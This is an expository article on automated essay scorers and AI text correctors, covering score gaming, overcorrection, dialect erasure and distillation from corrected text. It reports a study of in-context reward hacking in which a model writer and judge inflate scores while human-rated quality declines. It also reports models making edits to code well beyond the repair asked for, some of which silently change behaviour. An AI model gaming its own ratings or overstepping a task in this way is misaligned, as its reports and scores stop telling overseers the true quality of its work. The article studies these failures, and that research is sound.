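Most students who write for an automated scorer revise in good faith. They read its comments, change what it flags and submit the essay again. ETS sells Criterion, a classroom version of e-rater that works this way. The accuracy of its comments limits what students can achieve by revising in response to them.

Perelman cites studies from 2008 and 2010 in which Criterion found about 25 percent of the preposition errors in a text, and about 20 percent of its preposition flags were wrong. If an essay had 20 preposition errors, a student who followed every flag would fix about 5, leave about 15 uncorrected, and make roughly one false correction. For articles such as "a" and "the", Criterion found about 40 percent of the errors, and 10 percent of its flags were wrong.

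The revised essay is better than the first draft, since five repairs outweigh one mistake. But e-rater's score measures the improvement poorly, because the program counts only the errors it can detect. Once the student has dealt with the flags, the remaining preposition errors are ones Criterion can't detect, so e-rater counts none. Criterion also flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. Adding a fourth sentence removes the flag and makes the paragraph longer, which e-rater scores as better development, even if the student had nothing to add.

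Critics have long worried that this kind of feedback draws students toward surface faults and away from what they are trying to say. A 1995 review by Brock, listed in the bibliography of NCTE's statement, called an "exclusive focus on surface-level features" the most severe limitation of computerized text analysis. The bibliography also describes a major 2003 collection on automated scoring as informative, but notes that it contained no studies of how the programs affected classrooms.

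A higher machine score on the second draft can't show whether the student is learning to write. To check whether the second draft is better, human raters would have to score both drafts without knowing which came first. Testing whether the improvement lasts would require the student to write a new essay without the tool, which people would also score. A comparison group that practiced without automated feedback would help separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice.

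Looking at writing from outside the test would also help. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* used coursework from about 1,700 prospective graduate students, graded by trained raters. Those grades correlated at 0.31 with a single human rater's GRE essay scores and at 0.24 with e-rater's. Both correlations are low, so even a real gain on a timed essay may not mean much for a student's other writing.

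### Padding an answer for a language model

A language model can recognize that a paragraph repeats the one before it, so the old tricks might not work on it. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested several of them on a scorer built with GPT-5 models. The scorer grades a test run by Acuity Insights, where both researchers work. The test asks students how they would handle a situation, such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project, and is meant to measure skills such as collaboration rather than writing. The language model looks for relevant features in each answer, and a conventional formula combines them into a score from 1 to 5.

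The researchers took 545 real answers, altered them and scored them again. The originals averaged 54 words and a score of 3.11.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Add a summary of the situation | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
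| Rewrite in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewrite in more complex language | 3.22 |
| Match with a question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Match with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition, which had worked best against the early e-rater, lowered the score. Summarizing the situation made answers 77 percent longer but didn't raise their scores. Spelling errors had little effect until the researchers had corrupted more than 30 percent of the characters, by which point a person could barely read the text.

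The stock sentence raised scores by less than a fifth of a point. Walsh and Ivan point out that it has some relevant content, since being respectful is part of what the test measures. But a student could also memorize it. An answer to the wrong question lost 1.42 points if the two questions tested different skills, but only 0.73 if they tested the same one. A student with a good all-purpose answer about collaboration might therefore do reasonably well without engaging with the situation.

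Scorers built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can still reward repetition. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which repeating a response raised its score from one such scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Scorers probably respond differently to repetition because they assess different things. If a scorer checks whether an answer suggests a way to resolve a conflict, suggesting it twice adds nothing.

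Acuity's scorer was also designed to ignore writing quality, which an essay scorer has to assess. The researchers tried a fixed set of changes chosen in advance. Writers who can submit repeatedly and see their scores have a better chance of finding a change that raises them, even when the average effect of any single change is small.

### A model revising for its own ratings

Repeated revision against a score is easy to study in language models because they will revise as often as asked. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model rate an essay and suggest improvements, and another copy rewrite it. The two copies repeated this five times for each essay. Both had the same scoring guide, and neither was told that the other was a model. The instructions did not tell the writer to game the ratings.

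The researchers started with 23 human-written college application essays and ran the process with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The judge gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, plus an overall score. Human annotators with a background in the humanities used the same scoring guide. Three of them scored each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so they couldn't reward an essay just for having changed.

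With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, in which the measured reward improves without any training while the quality it stands for stagnates or declines. Here, the effect came entirely from the text that the two copies of the model passed back and forth.

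The judge's and the annotators' scores for conventions both rose throughout. For depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the later rounds, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model was fixing surface faults, as critics feared students would.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the writer and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. If the writer mistakes ornate description for vivid detail, for example, the judge will too, and will encourage more of it. But when the researchers had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay without the earlier drafts or feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A blind spot about essays should have misled the fresh copy as well. The inflation seems to depend on the conversation, perhaps because evidence that the writer followed its advice biases the judge toward a higher score.

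That explanation is also incomplete. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy was given. When both copies were given one round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider when both were given three. When one copy was given one round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge had the longer history. With only 23 starting essays, some of this pattern could be due to chance.

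The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its ratings were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to this inflation, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Other researchers found related effects at about the same time. Pan and colleagues describe work by Xu and colleagues in which a model's scores for its own output became more inflated as it kept revising. In another 2024 study, by a different team whose lead author is also named Pan, a model revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The harm in that study appeared in something the score didn't measure, whereas the judge in the essay experiment overrated the qualities it had been told to assess.

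## The errors and preferences of models that correct text

A correction can go wrong in several ways at once, whereas an essay score can only be too high or too low. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, defines an edit as a single coherent insertion, deletion or substitution, and separates what an edit does from why the writer made it. For each correction, a teacher model must decide whether anything is wrong, where the fault is, what should replace it, and how much else to change.

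In the draft that begins "The ferry leave at nine", a good teacher detects an error, locates it in the verb, changes "leave" to "leaves" and stops. A worse teacher might treat "usually" as an error or miss the wrong departure time. It might detect the error in the first sentence but attribute it to the noun. It might replace "leave" with "left", which is grammatical but wrongly changes the tense to the past. Or it might correct the verb and then rewrite the rest of the paragraph.

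### False corrections in grammar

Researchers test grammar correction by comparing a model's edits with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match the annotators' edits, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the model makes. Low precision suggests false corrections and overcorrection, while low recall means missed errors. The usual summary score combines them:

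F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula gives more weight to precision, on the view that a needless change is worse than a missed error.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on essays by learners of English. When the prompt only asked the models to fix all grammar and spelling errors, precision was often below 45 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 58 percent precision and 51 percent recall. When the prompt also told it to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, its precision rose to 70 percent, but its recall fell to 31 percent. The instruction reduced necessary corrections as well as needless changes, and F₀.₅ stayed at about 56.

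On a separate test set, a more detailed prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision to 82 percent, from about 53 percent with the simple request. The detailed prompt listed what to fix and what to leave alone, gave examples, and supplied 15 sentences at a time. With it, the model's F₀.₅ was within 0.4 points of that of the best single model trained specifically for the task. Recent models can evidently make restrained corrections, but they don't do so by default.

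Some developers deliberately make models overcorrect, because a model that changes more also catches more real errors. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a method that does this and then removes the excess changes.

Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, ran three small models on three English collections and found these precision figures:

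| Model | Web text with few errors | Learner essays | Text that annotators also edited for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4% | 58.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.0% | 54.8% | 76.7% |

The right-hand column is high partly because the annotators also made stylistic changes, so more of a model's restyling counted as correct. But precision also depends on how many errors the text contains, even when annotators follow the same rules. Suppose a teacher makes 10 needless changes in every 1,000 words, whatever the quality of the draft. If it also repairs 30 real errors in those words, its precision is 75 percent. In a better draft with only 4 errors to repair, its precision falls to 29 percent. As a student improves, a growing share of the corrections it receives may therefore be false.

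Many sentences have more than one acceptable correction, so an edit that differs from the annotators' may still be correct. Low precision therefore overstates the rate of false corrections, and none of these figures shows by how much.

Goto and colleagues also sampled eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the edits that recurred. They reasoned that a model would supply a missing article in much the same way each time, whereas its stylistic rewrites would vary. For the web text, keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight samples worked best, raising Llama's precision from 20 to 38 percent. Even then, about 60 percent of each model's unanimous edits didn't match the annotators'. Many of the models' needless changes are therefore consistent, at least for a given sentence, and not the result of chance variation between samples. The study doesn't show which features of the text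 trigger them.

A model's corrections can be far less precise in other languages than in English. In *Encode Errors* (2026), the precision of Qwen2.5 14B, meaning the share of its edits that matched a human correction, was 49 percent in English and 52 percent in German, but only 6.5 percent in Estonian. The best method tested raised the Estonian figure to 9 percent. A developer who checked this teacher only in English would not discover how few of its Estonian edits match human corrections.

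### Overcorrection in code and prose

Code is well suited to measuring how much a model changes beyond the necessary correction, because researchers can plant a bug in a working program and know exactly what the smallest repair is. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. In one function that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and a routine for resampling data. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

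The measure of overcorrection was the number of tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version of the function, minus the same figure for the smallest repair. The average excess across the leading models was 0.195, so a typical successful repair changed almost a fifth of the function unnecessarily. When the prompt also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so restraint did not worsen the results here, unlike in Claude's grammar corrections. One difference is that every function contained a bug, so leaving the code unchanged was never correct.

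A model's success rate is a poor guide to how much unnecessary editing it does. GPT-5.5, with high reasoning effort, repaired 82 percent of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Difficulty also doesn't explain the large edits, since the models were most successful at repairing errors in the start or end of a list slice, and those repairs had the largest excess.

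Zhu and colleagues then classified 530 of the largest successful repairs. Sixty-four percent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63 percent solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing solution. More seriously, 35 percent changed the function's return value or side effects in ways the tests didn't detect. Some large repairs are legitimate alternatives, but a human auditor examined 100 of the large repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82 percent of those with a clear verdict.

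A piece of prose has no single smallest correction, so researchers compare a model's edits with a person's. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) used SARI, which compares the edited text with both the original and a human-edited version. SARI separately scores how closely the words the model kept, deleted and added match the human editor's, then averages the three scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

Diab trained two kinds of small model on the same editing examples, each at 100 million and 300 million parameters. Rewriters regenerate the whole text, while cursor editors move through the draft, deleting and inserting words. On items that called for neutral wording, the rewriters scored 49.0 and 57.2, and the cursor editors scored 66.5 and 68.7. Leaving the text unchanged scored 69.1.

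Untouched text scores well because making a text neutral often takes few changes. To make "the mayor's disastrous plan" neutral, an editor might delete only "disastrous", so the original already matches the human version almost everywhere. But it still contains the loaded word, so the untouched text's score of 69.1 doesn't reflect good editing. The comparison shows that the rewriters lost more by changing words they should have kept than they gained by removing bias. On grammar items, both kinds of model beat the untouched text by 4 to 8 points.

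In another test, Diab gave the models the human-edited text with the original instruction, so nothing needed changing. The larger rewriter returned 48 percent of these texts unchanged, compared with 33 percent for the larger cursor editor, even though the cursor editor was better at limiting its changes. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a general-purpose model about five times the size, returned only 1 percent unchanged. Teachers are usually much larger than any of these models, so their rates could be very different, but a developer can't assume that a teacher that makes small edits will also leave finished text alone.

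### Finding the wrong fault

A teacher model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong and still misidentify the error. For *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025), six students wrote 4,048 solutions to mathematical word problems, and three experts marked the faulty steps. The strongest of the several models tested, a 2024 reasoning model called o1-mini, scored 94.7 percent on judging whether a solution was correct. When a solution was wrong, the step it identified exactly matched the experts' only 42 percent of the time.

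Exact agreement with the experts is a strict standard. In one problem, a train overtakes another of equal length, and the student correctly calculates that it gains 400 meters while passing. That distance is the combined length of both trains, so each is 200 meters long. The experts marked the calculation of 400 meters as the error, but a reasonable teacher might instead say that the student forgot to divide by two. Some of o1-mini's disagreements with the experts may be of this kind.

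Others were real mistakes. When students had left a solution unfinished, the calculations they had completed were often correct, and the experts usually marked no step as wrong, but o1-mini still flagged correct steps. GPT-3.5, a much older model, often rejected correct solutions because the student had skipped intermediate steps. This error is systematic because it depends on how fully the student writes out the work, and a model trained on such judgments could learn to pad its solutions.

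The written feedback was weak too. The experts gave o1-mini's feedback an average of 1.82 out of 3, the highest of the four models they rated, and often found it long and poorly aimed at the student's mistake. GPT-4, which judged the same model's feedback with the teachers' own feedback for comparison, gave it 4.70 out of 5. A developer who used a judge like this to filter a teacher model's feedback would let through much of the misdirected advice. Newer models may diagnose errors better, but the gap between how well models judge an answer and how well they locate its fault is a reason to measure the two separately.

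### When the draft misleads the teacher

In on-policy distillation, a teacher's rating of a token helps only if the teacher itself would reach a good answer by continuing the student's draft from that point. Song and Zheng's survey reported that teachers do worse the more student writing they continue from, and *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines why.

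The researchers took 85 of a small student model's incorrect solutions to mathematics problems that the teacher solved at least half the time on its own. They cut each solution at seven points, roughly an eighth of its length apart, and had the teacher write 16 continuations from each cut and 16 solutions from scratch. The teacher was right 82 percent of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29 percent of the time when it continued from the last cut, with most of the faulty solution in front of it. The share of continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 percent.

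The faulty reasoning in the text, not its length, caused the teacher's errors. When the researchers repeated the test on correct student solutions, the teacher's accuracy never fell below 93 percent. The problem was common in training. About a third of the tokens the student trained on came at points where the teacher would reach a right answer less than 20 percent of the time.

The teacher could still find errors. The researchers showed it the same partial solutions in numbered paragraphs and asked it to list the mistakes. A second model, which had the correct answer, judged 73 to 81 percent of the flagged errors to be valid, and the rate was almost the same whether the teacher continued the solutions badly or well. However, the test counted repeated mentions of an earlier error as valid, and it didn't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

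The teacher probably performs differently at judging a solution and continuing one because the two tasks call for different text. In most writing, the most likely next step builds on the previous ones. If a solution has wrongly stated that x is 12, the next line will likely use 12. To recover, the teacher would have to interrupt the solution, reject something it had been treating as settled, and then solve the rest correctly. When the teacher is asked for a critique, the likely continuation is a list of faults, and it can identify a real fault without solving the problem. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

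The teacher could use a critique. At a comparable point in the solution, its accuracy was 14 percent on the original drafts and 67 percent on drafts the student rewrote with the critique, which the teacher could also see. But the critique included the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show how much spotting errors alone would help.

### Changes to style, dialect and meaning

A misled teacher model is fairly easy to detect in mathematics because the problems have right answers. Stylistic preferences are harder to detect because each change may be acceptable by itself, but they become visible when researchers compare many edited texts with the originals.

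*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' revisions of student essays with the students' own. The 86 essays, about self-driving cars, were written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each came with an expert's feedback and the student's revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise.

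When the models could improve the essays without restrictions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. The students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5 percent. When asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Their revisions were also more emotional, with 37 to 54 percent more positive language and 24 to 38 percent more negative language.

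The researchers also converted each draft into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, whereas the models moved them much farther and in roughly the same direction. Both style and meaning affect a text's position, so the movement alone doesn't prove that the arguments changed. The edited texts are better evidence: one student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The expert's feedback might have prompted some additions like this, although the shifts in emotional tone were larger when the models didn't receive it.

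These models come from three companies, but they change text in the same direction. A developer who replaced one teacher with another, or averaged their corrections, might therefore still find the same preferences.

Model editing can also remove signs of where a writer comes from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to sort academic abstracts into eight groups by the author's native language, counting American and British English separately. After language models rewrote the abstracts, a classifier correctly identified as few as 11 percent of the British ones, about the rate expected from guessing, and labeled more texts as American. The training abstracts were published before ChatGPT, so the lack of machine-written prose in the training data could account for part of the drop.

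In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make texts "more professional and grammatically correct" and tracked particular expressions from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5 percent of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", compared with 56.3 percent of distinctive grammatical forms and 37.1 percent of distinctive vocabulary. The paper does not reconcile its two overall removal rates, 10 and 53 percent, so the ranking of the categories is more reliable than the exact figures. Asking for professional text also encouraged some of these changes. Still, "kindly" contains no error, and models correcting only grammar should have removed grammatical forms at the highest rate.

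African American English has its own consistent grammar, so changing it to standard English is a false correction unless the writer asked for it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on the beginnings of tweets in the dialect. All six preferred a standard English continuation to one that matched the dialect. Sentence structures such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. The models were continuing text rather than editing it, so the study suggests that a teacher's corrections might favor standard English but does not measure how often it would rewrite the dialect.

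### From biased scores to biased corrections

In Kucia and colleagues' study, language models scored grammar more harshly than human raters did. A model that scores grammar harshly might also over-edit grammar when it corrects text as a teacher. If so, developers could predict a teacher's false corrections from its scores, which are much easier to compare with human judgments than corrections are.

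This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured both scores and corrections. Kucia and colleagues collected scores, while Karpo and Chernodub, like Goto and colleagues, measured corrections. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both kinds of study. It gave essays lower scores than human raters did, and its grammar edits had the lowest precision of the three models in Goto's comparison. But the texts were different, and one model isn't enough to establish a relationship.

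The closest link between the preferences of models that score text and those of models that write it involves dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models, which score text during training, also favored standard English over African American English. The scoring and writing models were separate, however, so the shared preference doesn't show that a more biased scorer is also a more biased writer.

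There are also reasons to expect a weak relationship. The mathematics experiments show that a model can judge a text well and still fail to correct it. Correcting behavior also varies with the prompt. Changing the instructions and batch size raised Gemini's precision from 53 to 82 percent, and a single grammar score could hardly predict both results. A one-point deduction from every essay also doesn't show which sentences the scorer would change.

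A direct test would have the same models score and correct the same essays, with human scores and human corrections for comparison. If the hypothesis is right, the models that score grammar most harshly should also make the most needless grammar edits. Each model should also make more of those edits to the essays whose grammar it underrates most than to other essays that human raters consider equally good.

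## What a student learns from corrected text

A student that learns by imitation has only the teacher's corrected text, without the human corrections that researchers can compare it with. What the student learns from that text depends on the training loss, the number that training reduces.

### Matching the teacher's frequencies

The usual loss is cross-entropy. At each position in the corrected text, the student gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave the word only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. (Models work with tokens rather than whole words, but the calculation is the same.)

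Now take all the places in the training data where the preceding text, or context, is the same. Let p(w) be the share of those places where the corrected text continues with the word w, and let q(w) be the probability that the student gives to w. The average loss in that context is

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

and it splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log(p(w) ÷ q(w))

The first part depends only on the corrected text, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when, in each context, the student uses each word exactly as often as the corrected text does.

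The formula applies to every word in the corrected text, including the words the teacher left alone, and it doesn't depend on whether a word is right. If a teacher writes "however" in 30 percent of the sentences where "but" would do just as well, the student moves toward doing the same. It would move just as far if 30 percent of the sentences had needed "however".

Some methods give the student the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position instead of a single chosen word. In *Multi-Granularity Semantic Revision for Large Language Model Distillation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the loss for this case as the KL divergence itself, so it has the same minimum. Their method also corrects the student's draft. It looks at the positions where the teacher would have chosen a different token and finds the one where the two models' probabilities differ most. It then replaces the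 student's token there with the teacher's and has the student continue from that point. They call the replaced token an error, but the calculation measures only disagreement, which may be about style.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose the drafts contain 1,000 places where "me" is correct, and the teacher wrongly changes it to "I" in 100 of them.

If the 100 errors are scattered at random, "I" appears in about 10 percent of the corrected texts regardless of context. If "me" and "I" are the only options and the student gives "I" probability q, the loss is −0.9 log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q, which is lowest at q = 0.1. A student that always chooses its most likely word will then write "me" every time and repeat none of the teacher's errors.

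Now suppose the teacher's error rate is still 10 percent, but all 100 errors come after "between you and", where the teacher always makes the change. The student then learns to give "I" a probability of 1 in that context and 0 in the others, so it always writes "between you and I".

Choosing the most likely word works like a majority vote within each context. If "between you and" occurred 150 times and the teacher changed 100 of them, the student would give "I" a probability of 0.67 and write it every time, making the error more consistently than its teacher. If the phrase occurred 250 times with the same 100 changes, the probability would be 0.4 and the student would never write "I" there.

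Many models instead pick words at random according to their probabilities. A student that did this without adjusting the probabilities would repeat the scattered errors 10 percent of the time. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.6, the rate of scattered errors would fall to about 2.5 percent.

In real training, unlike in this calculation, the student moves toward the teacher's frequencies but may not reach them, because it starts with habits from earlier training and developers stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Long contexts also rarely repeat exactly, so the student has to treat similar contexts alike, and a habit it learned after "between you and" might spread to "for Maria and".

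Assuming that errors are scattered is optimistic. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, expect the errors in text from weak models and hurried people to be mostly systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning or social bias. In Goto and colleagues' grammar experiments, many needless edits recurred in all eight of a model's attempts at a sentence, which also suggests that the errors are systematic.

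### Training only on the edited words

A developer who doesn't want the student to copy a whole rewrite can apply the loss only to the words the teacher changed. In the pronoun example, this removes the 900 places where the teacher correctly left "me" alone from the training data. In the remaining 100, the corrected word is always "I", so the loss is lowest when the student gives "I" a probability of 1.

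If the errors are scattered, the edited contexts look like the unedited ones, and the student learns to prefer "I" everywhere. Even random false corrections now push the student in one direction, because the data no longer contain the correct decisions that outnumbered them.

Developers can counter this with a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting probabilities. Suppose the student starts out giving "I" a probability of 0.01, and the penalty is the KL divergence from its starting probabilities, measured at the 900 untouched places. If all 1,000 places count equally, the student settles at (100 + 900 × 0.01) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.11, which is almost the same as with full imitation. But if the developer averages the two groups separately and weights the averages equally, the 100 edits count as much as the 900 untouched places. The student then settles at (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 0.505,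 and "I" becomes its most likely word. Whether random errors fade or become the student's most likely output can depend on how heavily the developer weights the penalty.

Another option is to keep the untouched words in the loss. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) did this in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, with models that summarize doctor-patient conversations and corrections that clinicians and scribes had made in their normal work. Their method makes words the editor removed less probable, and words the editor added or kept more probable. If an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the training reinforces "patient" and "aspirin" as well as the new words. The method improved the summaries of both the small and the large model they tested. In the pronoun example, with equal weight on every word, it would bring the student back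 to 0.1.

### Full imitation and local edits compared

Yakovleva and colleagues compared these approaches directly and measured how each affected abilities it wasn't meant to change. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to follow six kinds of instruction about how to reason, such as using no commas, reasoning in a particular language or staying within a word limit. Simple scripts made some of the edits and GPT-5 made the rest. The edits averaged fewer than two tokens each, and a response could go through up to ten rounds of editing.

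They then measured how often each student followed the six trained instructions, how often it followed three new ones, and how many of 400 olympiad mathematics problems it solved when the prompt had no instruction about reasoning.

| Training | Trained instructions followed | New instructions followed | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's complete responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
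| Imitating its own responses, edits included | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning on compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Local edits, collected once before training | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Local edits, collected throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Imitating GPT-5 taught the student the instructions well but lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. On-policy local edits, the version that kept collecting edits from the current student, taught the instructions slightly better and lowered the score by only two points. The 18-point drop would have been easy to miss, because on problems from the same sources as the training data, the student that imitated GPT-5 still got 94 percent right, compared with 96 percent before training.

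The researchers attribute the 18-point drop to a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and Qwen3's. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't isolate style. GPT-5's responses may also have differed from Qwen3's in length or in how they solved the problems, and the researchers used a different penalty for the student trained on them. They point out that the student trained on its own edited responses kept its full score, so imitating whole responses isn't harmful in itself. But that student also learned far less, so its mathematics was less likely to change. A better test would be to train a student on GPT-5's solutions rewritten in Qwen3's style.

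The clearest comparison in the table is between two students trained on the same text. The student that imitated its own edited responses, with the loss applied to the whole response, reached 40 percent compliance, while the one trained on local edits collected once, with the loss applied only to the edits, reached 87 percent. This is probably because the edits were a very small part of each response, so most of the whole-response loss came from tokens the student would have written anyway. Unedited text dilutes the effect of real repairs as well as random false corrections.

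Local edits are therefore a good choice when the editor is accurate, and in this study it probably was. A script can check for commas or capital letters with near certainty, and the researchers discarded any response that still broke its instruction after ten rounds. They didn't test an editor that often makes false corrections, and the pronoun example suggests that with such an editor, local edits would do more harm than full imitation.

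The method included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty applied to the text the student wrote after each edit, and the researchers averaged it separately from the edits and gave the two equal weight. When they removed the penalty from the version with edits collected once, compliance with the trained instructions fell only from 87 to 85 percent, but compliance with new instructions fell from 68 to 30 percent and varied much more between training runs.

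The student trained on edits collected throughout training followed only 34 percent of the new instructions. The researchers suggest that, as the student improved, its remaining mistakes and the edits to them became specific to the six trained instructions. In a second student, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, on-policy local edits again gave the highest compliance, at 96 percent, compared with 90 percent for imitating GPT-5. The researchers didn't repeat the olympiad test with that student, so the evidence that full imitation damages other abilities comes only from Qwen3.

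*Edit, Don't Imitate* applies the same idea to on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's tokens without writing anything. Ye and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to solve geometry problems from diagrams. When the student got a problem wrong, the teacher received a written description of the diagram, a correct solution and the student's answer, along with an instruction to fix all errors with the smallest possible edits. The researchers kept only the tokens that the teacher, under that instruction, rated as less likely than the student had. These made up about 2 percent of the tokens in the wrong answers.

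The student's accuracy rose from 32 to 55 percent when the teacher was instructed to make small edits. It rose to 49 percent with an ordinary teacher that had the description but not this instruction. The small-edit method reached 50 percent even when the teacher was a frozen copy of the student.

But the two setups differed in more than the instruction. The small-edit teacher also had the correct solution, and its student received reinforcement learning on the problems it solved, which by itself raised accuracy to 45 percent. The narrower training also left out something useful, since the small-edit teacher's student recovered 63 percent of the details when tested on describing the diagrams, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary teacher's student.

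An older system, *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), included examples of leaving text alone in its training data. *Aligner* is a small model trained only to rewrite other models' answers. It first learned to copy answers unchanged, then learned by cross-entropy from answers that GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators had corrected. The copying warm-up improved its later corrections, perhaps because the unchanged answers balanced the edits, as the 900 untouched places do in the pronoun example.

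Aligner's rewrites made the answers of 11 models more helpful and less harmful on average. However, they lowered GPT-4's score on a truthfulness test by 0.2 to 1.2 percent, depending on the size of the corrector.

The researchers then paired original answers with Aligner's rewrites and trained another model to prefer the rewrites. Over three rounds, that model became safer and more helpful. But the rewrite always counts as the better answer, so any false correction in it becomes an example to follow. A systematic error in GPT-4's text could pass through Aligner to a model that had never trained on that text.

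### The teacher's style in the student's writing

If students move toward their teachers' frequencies, a teacher should be recognizable from its student's writing. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested this in *Who Taught You That?* (2025) with five teachers from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They had each teacher generate summaries, answers to questions with reasoning, and responses to instructions, then trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the output.

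They labeled every word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common sequences of four labels, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the teachers by these sequences and used it on the students' writing. Across seven datasets, it picked the right teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

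Less detailed comparisons, such as the overall similarity between a student's text and a teacher's or the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text, were almost useless for identifying the teacher. A classifier that used short sequences of words did nearly as well as the one that used parts of speech, and slightly better on one dataset. The students had evidently picked up both phrasing and sentence structure.

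These students imitated complete texts by their teachers, so the result doesn't show how strong the traces would be after training on corrections. A light correction keeps most of the student's own wording, but heavier revisions could leave clearer traces. For example, a student trained on the essay revisions in Abdulhai and colleagues' study would probably use fewer pronouns and more adjectives.

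In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) argue that even a correction of the student's own mistake follows the teacher's way of reasoning, which a smaller model can't reliably reproduce. They have the teacher write several corrections of each wrong solution. They then discard those with a wrong final answer and keep the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake are most probable under the student model. They score only these sentences because later steps are easy to predict once the mistake has been corrected.

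Two students trained this way had higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks than students trained with the other methods compared. Choosing corrections like this should reduce how much of the teacher's style the student has to learn. It could also favor a faulty step that both the teacher and the student are likely to produce, as long as the final answer is correct.

### Improving despite wrong critiques

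A student can improve by learning from a teacher's faulty text. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, along with answers of uneven quality, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They trained the student to produce each critique from the question and answer. In the tests, the student only answered new questions.

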